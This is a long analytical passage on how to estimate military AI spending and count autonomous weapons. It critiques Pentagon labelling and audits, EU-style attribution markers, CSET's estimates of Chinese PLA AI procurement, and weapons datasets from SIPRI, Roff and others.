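The people who label spending as AI have a stake in the result. Their office has a reason to apply the label generously if it expects extra money for AI, as with the "AI washing" that Dalton describes, and to avoid the label if it expects extra scrutiny.

A Pentagon fund for joint experiments shows how quickly the incentive can change. Army officials told GAO that they first understood the fund's money to be "free money" added to their research budget. In 2024 they learned that cuts elsewhere in that budget would offset whatever they received. The fund wasn't specific to AI, but a label that brought in AI money would create the same incentives. Offices would want the label if the money were extra but have little use for it if their other funding were cut to match, even if their projects stayed the same.

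Armed forces also have reasons to under-label their AI spending. A 2018 memo told units to coordinate with the Joint AI Center on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, which a unit could avoid by describing its project as data analysis. Calling a weapon autonomous can trigger a senior review. Research officials said that departments withhold data partly because they worry about how it would be used. When GAO suggested letting the research office certify the departments' research budgets, all three departments objected, citing delays, extra work and lost independence. None of this proves that any office has deliberately mislabelled a project, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

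Without a common rule, even honest officials would disagree about what to count as AI spending. When GAO surveyed 39 Pentagon organisations for its 2022 report, half of the respondents used the definition of AI in the 2020 law, 24 per cent used the one in the Pentagon's own strategy, and most of the rest used something else. The Pentagon's 2023 lexicon may have narrowed these differences, but it doesn't set a rule for attributing spending to AI.

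Some offices may not know they have bought AI, because sellers sometimes add it without being asked, according to GAO. One civilian agency bought software to track building maintenance and received a chatbot with it. Staff costs are also hard to label. MeriTalk reports that GAO found the Pentagon can't fully identify who belongs to its AI workforce.

An AI tag can't be more reliable than the payment record it is attached to. Khan (2026) told Congress in *DOD Financial Management* that the Pentagon is the only one of the 24 agencies under the same audit law that has never passed a full audit of its financial statements. For 2025, it could not give its auditors enough evidence to form an opinion, and they listed 26 material weaknesses, meaning serious faults in how it keeps its books. The parts of the Pentagon that auditors could not assess hold at least 64 per cent of its budgetary resources.

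The Pentagon aims to pass its audit by the end of 2028, but passing would not show that AI spending is tagged correctly. Auditors check financial statements, which have no entry for AI, so they would have no reason to test the tags. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon also plans to focus on finding evidence for its largest balances and to put off repairing many of its routine controls for at least two years. Tagging depends on those controls, since thousands of people have to enter the right code every time. The Marine Corps has passed its audit every year since 2023, so it is a sensible place to try tagging first.

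### The European Union's climate markers

Governments have met this problem before with other spending that cuts across budget lines, such as spending on climate change. A railway, a farm subsidy and a research grant may all reduce emissions, but each also serves other purposes, so no finance ministry could say exactly how much of a railway's cost is climate spending.

The European Union uses three markers to track its climate spending. The European Commission counts 100 per cent of a programme's cost if climate is its main purpose, 40 per cent if the programme contributes significantly but has another main purpose, and nothing if the contribution is negligible. The categories come from the OECD's "Rio markers" for foreign aid, which sort projects by purpose. The Commission added the percentages to check its spending against targets of 20 per cent of the EU budget for 2014 to 2020 and 30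 per cent for 2021 to 2027.

In the attribution formula, the markers limit each programme's share w to 0, 0.4 or 1. Instead of estimating a precise share, an official makes the fairly easy decision of whether AI is the programme's main purpose, a significant one, or neither. Two officials are more likely to agree on this, and an auditor can check the answer against the programme's documents. The result is less accurate, because the 40 per cent is a convention and a programme's true share may be 5 per cent or 80.

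The EU's experience also shows that a spending target can encourage officials to apply a label too broadly. The Commission reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014 to 2020, just enough to meet its goal. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the figure was at least €72 billion too high. Most of the excess came from farm subsidies, which are very large and often had only a weak link to the climate. Spending on aircraft and ships could easily inflate a military AI total in the same way.

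### Markers on four defence programmes

Suppose a defence ministry has four programmes, worth $2,000 million in total, and applies the EU's markers to them. The last column gives the cost of the AI components, which in practice the ministry would not know.

| Invented programme | Cost ($ million) | Marker | Counted as AI ($ million) | Actual AI components ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition research | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
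| Drones with navigation software | 900 | 40% | 360 | 45 |
| Command network with AI tools | 400 | 40% | 160 | 80 |
| Howitzers | 600 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | | **620** | **225** |

The markers give $620 million, almost three times the cost of the AI components. The two programmes in the middle category account for $520 million of this, so the total depends mostly on the middle weight, a percentage that nobody measured. Raising that weight by 10 percentage points adds $130 million. It would have to be just under 10 per cent for the total to match the true $225 million.

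The total depends even more on how an official classifies the drones. It rises to $1,160 million if the official decides that AI is their main purpose, and falls to $260 million if the official decides that it is a minor feature. Either choice would be defensible for a drone that a soldier steers most of the time.

The weight also affects growth rates, so keeping it fixed from year to year does not solve the problem. The next table shows what happens if the ministry doubles its target-recognition research, or instead buys twice as many of the same drones.

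| Middle weight | Total now ($ million) | If AI research doubles | If drone purchases double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 330 (+43%) | 320 (+39%) |
| 20% | 360 | 460 (+28%) | 540 (+50%) |
| 40% | 620 | 720 (+16%) | 980 (+58%) |
| 60% | 880 | 980 (+11%) | 1,420 (+61%) |

With a weight of 10 per cent, buying more drones and doubling AI research raise the AI total by about the same amount. At 40 per cent, buying more drones raises it by 58 per cent, while doubling AI research raises it by only 16 per cent. A high middle weight therefore has the same flaw as the full-cost rule, because it makes ordinary rearmament look like a large increase in AI spending.

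For defence, a 40 per cent weight is probably too high for anything with an engine. A ministry could set the weight by pricing the AI components in a sample of middle-category programmes every few years, with separate weights for vehicles and for software-heavy systems such as command networks. It could also publish the amount in each category before applying any weights. In the example, that means $100 million mainly for AI, $1,300 million partly for AI and $600 million in neither category. Readers could then apply their own weight and see whether growth came from AI research or from drones.

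For the 2021 inventory, the Pentagon's Joint AI Center divided projects into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", which is close to a set of markers without the percentages. GAO could not publish the definitions because the Pentagon considers them sensitive, so outsiders can't tell which category a drone or a data centre would fall into. Publishing the definitions, with a dollar amount for the programmes in each category, would reveal more about American military AI spending than another single total.

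## Estimating AI spending in China and other states that publish little

China publishes a yearly defence budget but no figure for military AI, and nothing comparable to the Pentagon's searchable budget documents. Outsiders have to rely on the purchasing records that Chinese military buyers post online. The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which concluded in 2021 that China's armed forces probably spend more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, based on contracts with a known value of $49 million.

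### From 66,207 notices to $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces) and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. The notices were for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. Many were requests or calls for bids, and 21,086 announced contract awards. Of these awards, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner. The others were marked confidential or secret.

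The researchers searched the names of the public awards for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm", "robot" and "learning", and found 523 matches. They then read the matches and removed 180 false ones. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, appears in contracts for military education as well as in "machine learning". That left 343 contracts, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

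The rule for keeping a contract was broad. It included contracts for ready-made drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, but excluded those for wing parts and "intelligent welding systems".

To turn 1.9 per cent into money, Fedasiuk and colleagues needed a figure for all Chinese spending on military equipment. China last published a breakdown in 2017, when equipment took 41 per cent of the budget. They applied that percentage to the official budget for 2021, which was $209 billion, and then applied the AI share:

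$209 billion × 0.41 × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion

The prices of the contracts play no part in this calculation. Only 205 of the 343 listed one, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data. The average was about $240,000. (A footnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, which would be about $500 million. The average price shows that it should be about 350 million yuan.)

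If the 138 contracts without a price cost the same on average as the 205 with one, all 343 would total $82 million over eight months, or roughly $120 million a year. The published estimate is 13 times as large.

### How the result moves

Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor, because research money and secret projects would probably add to it. But it is only a floor if AI takes at least as large a share of the money as it does of the contracts. Counting contracts gives the $1,300 alarm the same weight as the $3 million platform. The share by value is

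share by number × (average price of an AI contract ÷ average price of any contract)

If AI contracts cost half as much as the average contract, AI's share of the money is half of 1.9 per cent, and the estimate falls to about $0.8 billion. CSET put the raw award data online, so anyone can calculate AI's share by value for the contracts that list a price.

The next table applies different shares to the same $86 billion of equipment spending. The first four rows use counts from the 2020 data, and the last three add an invented assumption.

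| Share applied | AI share | Estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All public contracts, by number (the published estimate) | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| Contracts awarded by the PLA's five service branches only | 5.0% | 4.3 |
| Contracts awarded by everyone else, mostly state-owned companies | 1.1% | 0.9 |
| All public contracts, leaving out AI contracts for vehicles | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| By value, if the average contract costs twice as much as an AI contract | 0.9% | 0.8 |
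| By value, if it costs ten times as much | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| By number, if one in ten confidential or secret awards is for AI | 2.8% | 2.4 |

The second row is arguably the right one. The service branches (the army, navy, air force, rocket force and the then Strategic Support Force, which handled space and cyber operations) awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts, but 188 of the 343 for AI. Most of the other buyers were arms manufacturers and their subsidiaries. When a missile company buys a sensor, it recovers the cost in the price of the missile, so counting its contracts alongside the PLA's own partly counts the same money twice. An analyst who wants to know what the PLA buys could reasonably exclude these contracts, which would raise the estimate from $1.6 billion to $4.3 billion.

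The fourth row deals with the confusion between "uncrewed" and "autonomous". About a third of the AI contracts (121) were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and Fedasiuk and colleagues say it is hard to tell from the notices whether an aircraft flies itself or is remotely piloted. Some of the 121 surely belong in an AI count, so 1.2 per cent is a lower limit as far as this uncertainty is concerned.

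Going by their number alone, secret contracts would add little to the estimate. The data contain about 2,500 confidential or secret awards, and even if a tenth of them were for AI, the estimate would rise only to $2.4 billion. That share is a guess, but every notice in the collection has a name, including the secret ones, so searching those names for the same 14 terms could in principle give a better figure.

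However, the collection probably omits most of the money. If the average public contract costs the same as the average AI contract, as the published estimate in effect assumes, the 18,354 contracts are worth about $6.6 billion a year, or 8 per cent of the $86 billion. Nobody has searched the other 92 per cent, which presumably includes the warships, fighters and missiles. The estimate applies the 1.9 per cent AI share of the small public contracts to this unseen part as well. If the real share there is 0.5 per cent, China spends $0.5 billion a year in total on AI equipment. If it is 5 per cent, China spends $4.1 billion.

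Better intelligence about Chinese shipyards would not settle this by itself, since the AI share of a warship depends on the attribution rule.

### A floor for equipment and a ceiling for research

News coverage often puts the Chinese figure at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. The upper number comes from an earlier CSET paper by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, which put China's spending on defence-related AI research in 2018 at no more than about $2.7 billion, "and possibly much less".

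One number is a minimum for equipment spending and the other is a maximum for research spending, so they don't form a range. Together they imply that China spends at least $1.6 billion, but they give no upper limit, because equipment spending could be any amount above its minimum.

Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless use the range to conclude that China's military AI spending is probably "on par" with America's. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported to a wider audience that China spends about the same as the US. For American spending in 2020, Fedasiuk and colleagues used figures of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Their Chinese search terms included "unmanned" and "autonomous", so the Chinese estimate should be compared with the sum of the two American figures,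 $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Chinese spending of $1.6 billion would be between a third and two thirds of that. These figures are consistent with parity, but also with the US spending three times as much as China.

CSET later compared Chinese and American military purchases of AI over the same months of 2020, counting 119 Chinese contracts and 300 American ones. The first study had found 343 Chinese contracts for that period, nearly three times as many. Using 119 in the original calculation, with everything else unchanged, would cut the $1.6 billion estimate to less than $0.6 billion. CSET also warned that the pandemic was disrupting supply chains during those months, so purchases in 2020 may not be typical.

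### CSET's count for 2023 and 2024

CSET has since gathered much larger collections of Chinese records. The main one is in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which identifies 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totalled $535.5 million.

They used more than 200 Chinese search terms to find candidate notices, then classified each one in two ways. They checked the contract's title against a second set of word lists, and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to classify the notice according to a written definition. They accepted the result when the two methods agreed and had a person decide when they didn't. This design is sensible, but it misses cases where both methods are wrong in the same direction. The title words that counted in favour of AI included "software",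 "simulation", "analysis" and "Beidou", the Chinese satellite navigation system.

The definition is also broad, covering hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI as well as data collection and processing, and excluding only medical systems. Much of this falls in the outer rings of AI spending, the enabling goods and platforms. One of the larger contracts, worth $5.1 million, was for a system to gather and use large amounts of data, and its title does not mention AI.

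The 2020 study found 343 Chinese military AI contracts with a known value of $49 million over eight months. The newer collection has 1,249 notices worth $183.2 million for the eight months from May to December 2024, almost four times as much on either measure. But it used more than 200 search terms, up from 14, and a different definition of AI, so nobody can tell how much of the increase reflects real growth in purchases. Cornillie's counts of the Pentagon's budget have the same problem.

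Growth figures within the newer collection are more reliable because the method stayed the same. McFaul and colleagues lack some records for January to April 2023, so they compare May to December of 2023 and 2024. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which they call a 16 per cent increase, but it is 20 per cent. The known value rose more slowly, by 12.5 per cent from $162.8 million. They conclude that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases. It may have, but they don't report the PLA's total number of notices for each year. If that total also rose by 20 per cent, the AI share of notices would not have changed.

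For the same reason, the study can't update the $1.6 billion. The original calculation multiplied equipment spending by AI's share of contracts, and calculating that share requires a total for all contracts. The new data do show a larger visible amount. If the unpriced contracts cost as much as the priced ones, the 2,857 notices are worth about $730 million over two years, or $370 million a year. The annual figure is three times the visible amount for 2020 but less than a quarter of the published floor.

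The study also shows that counting contracts can give a very different picture from adding up their value. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts and sorted them by type. Companies with no declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But they received $100.8 million, about a quarter of the recorded value, while state-owned companies received $242.9 million. Contracts averaged $747,340 for state-owned companies and $170,048 for companies with no declared state ownership. The 2021 estimate assumed that a share of contracts closely approximates a share of money, which is clearly not true for these suppliers.

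### What the PLA asks for

The third CSET collection contains requests to suppliers, not contract awards. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, using the same classification method. They read a large subset, mainly those about command, communications, intelligence and targeting. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to make and detect deepfakes.

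Most of the requests had small budgets, many gave suppliers only three to six months to deliver, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a military trying out many ideas cheaply, and the evidence supports that reading for its public purchasing. They do not add up the requests or count them by purpose, because many were too vague or fitted several purposes. They also could not tell which requests led to a working system.

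So the report does not revise the spending estimate either, and using it to build a new one would be a mistake. A request shows what a buyer wants, so it is even further from actual spending than a contract ceiling is. It is also unclear how the 9,000 requests relate to the 2,857 awards from the same two years. Some requests presumably failed, some led to unpublished awards, and some awards never had a public request.

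Other researchers will find it hard to check Probasco and colleagues' findings because the requests are no longer online. The paper doesn't cite individual documents, partly for that reason and partly because the documents are sensitive. The missing records also make it harder to build a time series. If China publishes fewer notices in 2027 than in 2024, a count of AI contracts could fall even if the PLA is buying more. An analyst can partly guard against this by saving every notice on the day it appears and reporting AI as a share of all notices saved, but that doesn't help if China hides AI contracts more often than others.

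### Which Chinese total

Any estimate that applies an AI share to Chinese military spending also depends on a disputed total. The official 2025 budget was 1.78 trillion yuan ($245.2 billion), according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026), while SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion that year. The official figure leaves out several kinds of spending that SIPRI's definition includes.

CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* collects the competing totals for 2024. The official budget is the lowest, at about $231 billion. SIPRI estimates $313.7 billion, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) estimates $325 billion. The Pentagon said in 2025 that real spending may be 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure, which would be $305 billion to $377 billion for 2024. In 2002 it thought the true figure might be as much as four times the official one.

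In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, reported that China now spends more on military equipment than the United States does (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). It put Chinese procurement in 2024 at $158 billion, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon's (*China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*, 2026). That would be 68 per cent of China's official budget, compared with the 41 per cent that China reported for equipment in 2017. Either equipment's share of the budget has risen sharply, or the consultancy counts a good deal of spending outside the budget or converts yuan at a rate that gives a higher dollar figure.

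The next table shows what the 2021 method would give for 2024 with each total, assuming that equipment still takes 41 per cent of the total and AI still takes 1.9 per cent of equipment spending. The last row needs only the second assumption.

| Total used for 2024 | $ billion | Implied AI spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 231 | 1.8 |
| SIPRI | 313.7 | 2.4 |
| IISS | 325 | 2.5 |
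| Total adjusted for Chinese prices | 471 | 3.7 |
| Equipment only, Long Term Strategy Group | 158 | 3.0 |

Every row uses the same 1.9 per cent share from 2020, so none is a new estimate of AI spending. The results differ only because estimates of China's total military spending differ. A reported doubling of China's military AI spending to $3 billion could therefore come entirely from a new estimate of spending on other things, such as tanks and ships.

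### Exchange rates and Chinese prices

The $471 billion in the table comes from a 2024 study by Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham. According to CSIS, they converted yuan to dollars using purchasing power instead of the market exchange rate. Wages and many goods are cheaper in China, so a yuan buys more there than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States. They used separate rates for different kinds of spending, and their total is about 1.4 times the figure at market rates.

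An adjustment of this kind makes sense for a whole military, but it is harder to apply to AI. Suppose that $1 exchanges for 7 yuan, but that 4 yuan pays for as much engineering work in China as $1 does in America. Imported processors cost the same everywhere, so there the right rate is still 7. Now take two invented AI projects that each cost 7 million yuan, or $1 million at the exchange rate:

| | Wages (million yuan) | Imported processors (million yuan) | American equivalent |
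|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | 5.6 | 1.4 | 5.6 ÷ 4 + 1.4 ÷ 7 = $1.6 million |
| Computing project | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1.4 ÷ 4 + 5.6 ÷ 7 = $1.15 million |

The software project is worth 39 per cent more than the computing project, although the PLA paid the same for both. Nobody outside China knows how its military AI spending is split between engineers and processors, so nobody can choose the right rate for the total. Multiplying $1.6 billion by 1.4 gives $2.2 billion, but the 1.4 is based on everything the military buys, including fuel and soldiers' pay. If imported hardware makes up a larger share of AI spending than of military spending overall, the correct multiplier is closer to 1.

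Comparing AI's share of the PLA's contracts in different years avoids most of this difficulty, because it does not require converting anything into dollars.

### Work that civilians pay for

Some of the cost of developing the AI that a military uses never appears in its budget, because a company developed the technology for other customers. iFlytek Digital, a Chinese speech-recognition company, won 20 PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. The contract price may cover adapting the software, but it probably covers little of what the company and its former parent, iFlytek, spent over the years developing speech recognition.

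China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian firms and universities to compete for defence work and share technology with the armed forces. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that many of the PLA's private AI suppliers had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state. This support raises the Chinese state's spending on AI but lowers the PLA's recorded spending, because it lets suppliers charge the PLA less.

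Chinese civilian spending on AI is so large that counting even a small share of it as military would greatly change an estimate based on contract data. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. Counting 1 per cent of that as military would add $1.4 billion, almost as much as the whole 2021 estimate. There is no obvious way to show that 1 per cent is a better choice than 0.1 or 5 per cent.

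American writers sometimes cite military-civil fusion as a reason to think that China's true military AI spending is far above the visible amount, but the argument applies at least as strongly to the United States. Rhodium puts China's AI build-out at only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. The Star's report gives Palantir, an American data-analysis company with civilian and military customers, as an example of how dual-use technology enters defence, through a US Army contract worth up to $10 billion. Adding 1 per cent of each country's civilian AI investment to its military total would raise the American total by five to seven times as much as the Chinese one. Adding it only for China would make Chinese spending appear to surge because of an accounting choice.

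The cleaner way to measure spending is to count what the armed forces pay and report civilian investment separately. This understates what either military can draw on, but, as SIPRI warns, spending does not measure military strength.

### Figures from other states

A few other governments have announced sums for military AI. None is a national total, and each covers something different.

France comes closest to publishing a figure for military AI alone. In 2024 its armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency with an announced budget of about €300 million a year. That budget probably leaves out most of the AI that manufacturers build into aircraft and missiles.

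India's defence ministry has set aside 1 billion rupees a year, roughly $12 million, for projects under its defence AI agency. The $1.6 billion figure for China is more than 130 times as large, but this ratio is not a valid comparison of the two countries' spending. The Indian figure covers one fund for AI projects, while the Chinese one is meant to cover all AI-related equipment, including ready-made drones. Indian forces also buy drones, but from other budgets.

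The United Kingdom announced in 2025 that it would put more than £1 billion into a "digital targeting web", a network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. That total covers several years and pays for communications as well as AI. Britain also aims to spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on "novel technologies", a category that includes more than drones and AI. The AI Index's contract total for Britain happens to match CSET's $1.6 billion for China, but the British figure covers the whole public sector.

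Russia's AI spending is hard to estimate because most of its national defence budget is classified. The classified part is likely to contain most weapons spending, which an AI share applied to the rest of the budget would not cover.

### Which of these figures can be compared

| Figures | Can they be compared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of contracts by PLA service branches and by other buyers, 2020 | Yes, by number | Same search, same months, no currency conversion |
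| Chinese AI award notices, May to December 2023 and 2024 | Roughly | Same method, but the total number of notices is unknown |
| Chinese AI contracts in 2020 and in 2023–24 | No | Different search terms and definitions |
| China's $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion | No | A minimum for equipment and a maximum for research |
| China's $1.6 billion and the Pentagon's AI request | No | An extrapolated share of equipment spending and an unitemised request |
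| SIPRI's military totals for China and the US | With care | Same definition, but market exchange rates understate what China can buy |
| France's €300 million and India's 1 billion rupees | No | Both are yearly budgets for AI, but for bodies with different tasks |
| Britain's £1 billion and any yearly figure | No | Several years of spending on a wider network |

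## Counting autonomous weapons instead of money

Some researchers count weapons instead of money. This avoids several problems with spending estimates, since the count doesn't depend on the value of the yuan or on which budget line paid for a drone. Arms makers also advertise their products, even in countries that publish little about military spending. But researchers still have to decide what makes a weapon autonomous. Most of them also count types of weapon, so a prototype can add as much to the total as a drone that an army buys by the thousand.

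### Building a dataset

A dataset of autonomous weapons is usually a large table. The researcher sets a rule for which weapons to include, such as every armed drone in service in ten named countries. Each weapon has a row, and separate columns record whether it moves, detects targets, selects one and engages it by itself. Other columns record its country, maker and status, such as in development, in service or cancelled.

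The functions need separate columns because a single label for the whole weapon is uninformative and also hard to assign. Conn explains in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (2025) that the parts of a weapon depend on each other in complicated ways. It is therefore hard to say which added part makes a human-controlled weapon autonomous.

Even a single column in a weapons dataset can be ambiguous. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can select and engage targets by itself. Conn (2016) reports in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that Heather Roff, who built one of the early datasets, objects that it is unclear whether "select" means anything more than "detect". Suppose a radar shows a gunner 40 objects and marks five as threats. One coder might record that the radar selected five targets, and another that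 the gunner did the selecting.

To find out how much this matters, two people can code the same weapons without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they code 100 weapons for target selection and each marks 20 as "yes". They agree on 14 of the yeses and on 74 noes, so they agree about 88 weapons. But most weapons are an easy "no", and two people who each picked 20 at random would agree about 68 on average. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

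κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each coder counts 20 weapons that can select targets, but publishing only that total would not show that they disagree about 12 weapons, or that 26 weapons were counted by at least one of them.

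### SIPRI's 381 systems and Roff's 284

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) contains the most detailed older dataset. It lists 381 military systems from 12 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel. Of these, 195 were unarmed, 175 were weapons, and the status of the other 11 was unclear. The researchers looked for three independent sources for each system but often could not find them, so they added a colour code for the reliability of the information. The code helps readers judge the evidence, although two people could still interpret the same good source differently.

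SIPRI coded functions in five areas, and mobility was the most common. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion to some degree. Most of those with autonomous navigation only followed coordinates that a person had entered, which the researchers thought was arguably not true autonomy.

The second most common area was targeting, with 154 systems. They divide up as follows:

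| What the system can do | Number |
|---|---|
| Find targets for others, without weapons of its own (one system's armed status is unknown) | 24 |
| Find or track targets for a person who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Assist a person in the same way, but perhaps also attack by itself | 31 |
| Attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |

The dataset contains 49 autonomous weapons if only the clear cases count, and up to 80 if the uncertain ones do too. A newspaper could also report 154 or 381 "autonomous systems" from the same research. Most of the 49 defended ships, vehicles or bases against incoming projectiles, usually with a person supervising, much like the Phalanx gun.

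These numbers don't measure what share of the world's weapons is autonomous, because a system generally needed some autonomous function to be included in the dataset. They are also a poor count of AI. Target-recognition software had worked in much the same way since the 1970s, by comparing a sensor signal with stored templates, and in 2017 machine learning was still used for this purpose only in experimental research. If AI means machine learning, the number of AI weapons in service was close to zero, even though dozens of weapons could attack by themselves.

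Roff's 2016 survey covered 284 weapon systems from major manufacturers in five large arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. Roff coded about 20 abilities as present or absent and combined them into three indices of self-mobility (movement), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few if any had self-determination.

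It isn't clear how many of the 284 were in service. Conn quotes Roff as saying that the survey covered deployed systems, but *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), by Article 36, a campaign group that worked on the project with Roff, describes the database as covering "currently deployed and emerging" ones. Article 36 gives the Brimstone missile as an example from the study. SIPRI left out guided munitions, mainly because there were too many to research. An air force that replaced its old missiles with self-guiding ones could therefore look more autonomous in Roff's data but not in SIPRI's.

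That boundary has become harder to draw. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, which covers 2025, finds that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. Anyone repeating the 2017 mapping today would have to decide which of these drones to exclude as munitions, and that decision could affect the total more than any real change in autonomy.

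### Loitering munitions and a country ranking

Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area, find or receive a target, and crash into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) covers 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. All 24 seem to have some automated or autonomous navigation. Makers or other sources describe at least eight as having software that recognises targets or objects. Most of the 24 are advertised as needing a person to approve the attack.

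The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s, is the model that experts most often describe as an autonomous weapon, because it can search an area for enemy radar signals and dive on their source without an operator's approval. However, it is not one of the eight. It needs only a list of radio frequencies, not image recognition, so an analyst who used target-recognition software as a stand-in for autonomy would miss it.

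Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Only the Kargu-2 is also among the eight counted for target recognition. The count is therefore 24 for navigation, at least eight for target recognition and two for AI.

The full entries are in a separate document, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), in which Watts and Bode give a source for each claim and ask readers to report errors. The sources include sales brochures and social media posts. Watts and Bode call the entries indicative and say they cannot tell whether armed forces have used the listed functions. They made a similar catalogue of air defence systems in 2021.

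*The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (Haner and Garcia, 2019), the best-known ranking of countries, lists the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors in autonomous weapons. It compares their efforts to build such weapons, their records with advanced military hardware, and their expertise in AI software. Software expertise includes patents, research papers and the number of AI researchers, so a country can do well partly because of its civilian laboratories.

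Israel is missing from the top five because the journal's word limit forced Israel, Japan and India into a supplement, according to Haner's research page, *Organizing Peace*. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) lists Israel among the few places that used to lead the field, along with the United States, Western Europe and South Korea, so a top five without it is hard to take as a world ranking. The EU also appears as a single competitor, although Haner and Garcia acknowledge that its members disagree. Several develop military robots, while Austria has joined the campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

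### Newer datasets

Newer datasets mostly cover drones or countries, not autonomous functions. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) covers the spread of drones and comes with a codebook, so other researchers can check and extend it. The Vertical Flight Society's *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (2023) lists size, payload, range and speed, but has no column for autonomy. Both can help establish which drones exist and who has them, but neither is a count of autonomous weapons.

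The *Global Military AI Tracker* is more recent and has information on deals from 2024 to 2026. It includes countries with large military budgets or armies, middle powers, and any others with documented defence AI activity. It records policies and institutions as well as purchases. But it leaves out the United States and China, so it can't be used to assess the rivalry that most arms-race claims are about.

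The function-by-function datasets agree that software that moves a weapon is far more common than software that decides what to attack. In SIPRI's data the numbers are 277 and 49. All 24 models in the loitering munitions data navigate by themselves, but most reportedly wait for a person's approval. Roff's finding that few if any weapons set their own goals is consistent with this. Comparing the datasets can't show growth or decline, because each has different rules and covers a single period. The fall from 381 systems in 2017 to 24 in 2023 therefore doesn't show that autonomous weapons became less common.

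### Models, purchases, deployments and use

A system in a dataset may be anything from a mock-up at a trade fair to a weapon that soldiers use every day. SIPRI's 381 systems included 131 still in development and 11 that had been cancelled. Another 225 were listed as "development completed", which doesn't mean that anyone bought them.

Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, a drone that attacks radars, shows how many years can separate a weapon's first display from its entry into service. Watts and Bode record that its maker first displayed it in 2017, began production in late 2019 and planned to deliver 104 by 2025. It was due to enter service only after 2025. The drone adds only one to a count of models, in 2017. It adds 104 to a count of purchases, spread over several years, and nothing to a count of weapons in service until after 2025.

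Combat use is the hardest step to observe. Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey have acquired the Harpy, but Bode and Watts say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded it in autonomous mode. The drone may have an autonomous attack function for decades without anyone outside the user's armed forces knowing whether that function has ever been used.

### Replicator's missing total

The American Replicator programme shows why purchases and deployments need separate counts. The Pentagon announced it in 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to counter China. The programme fell short of that goal, and the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025. There is no official public total for the drones it delivered.

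Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* gives several reasons for Replicator's failure. Some of the systems the Pentagon considered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Those it chose had technical faults, worked badly with existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to make in the numbers required. Replicator also had no budget line, so officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere. The article is a commentary and doesn't give figures for the individual drones, but its account would explain why thousands never arrived.

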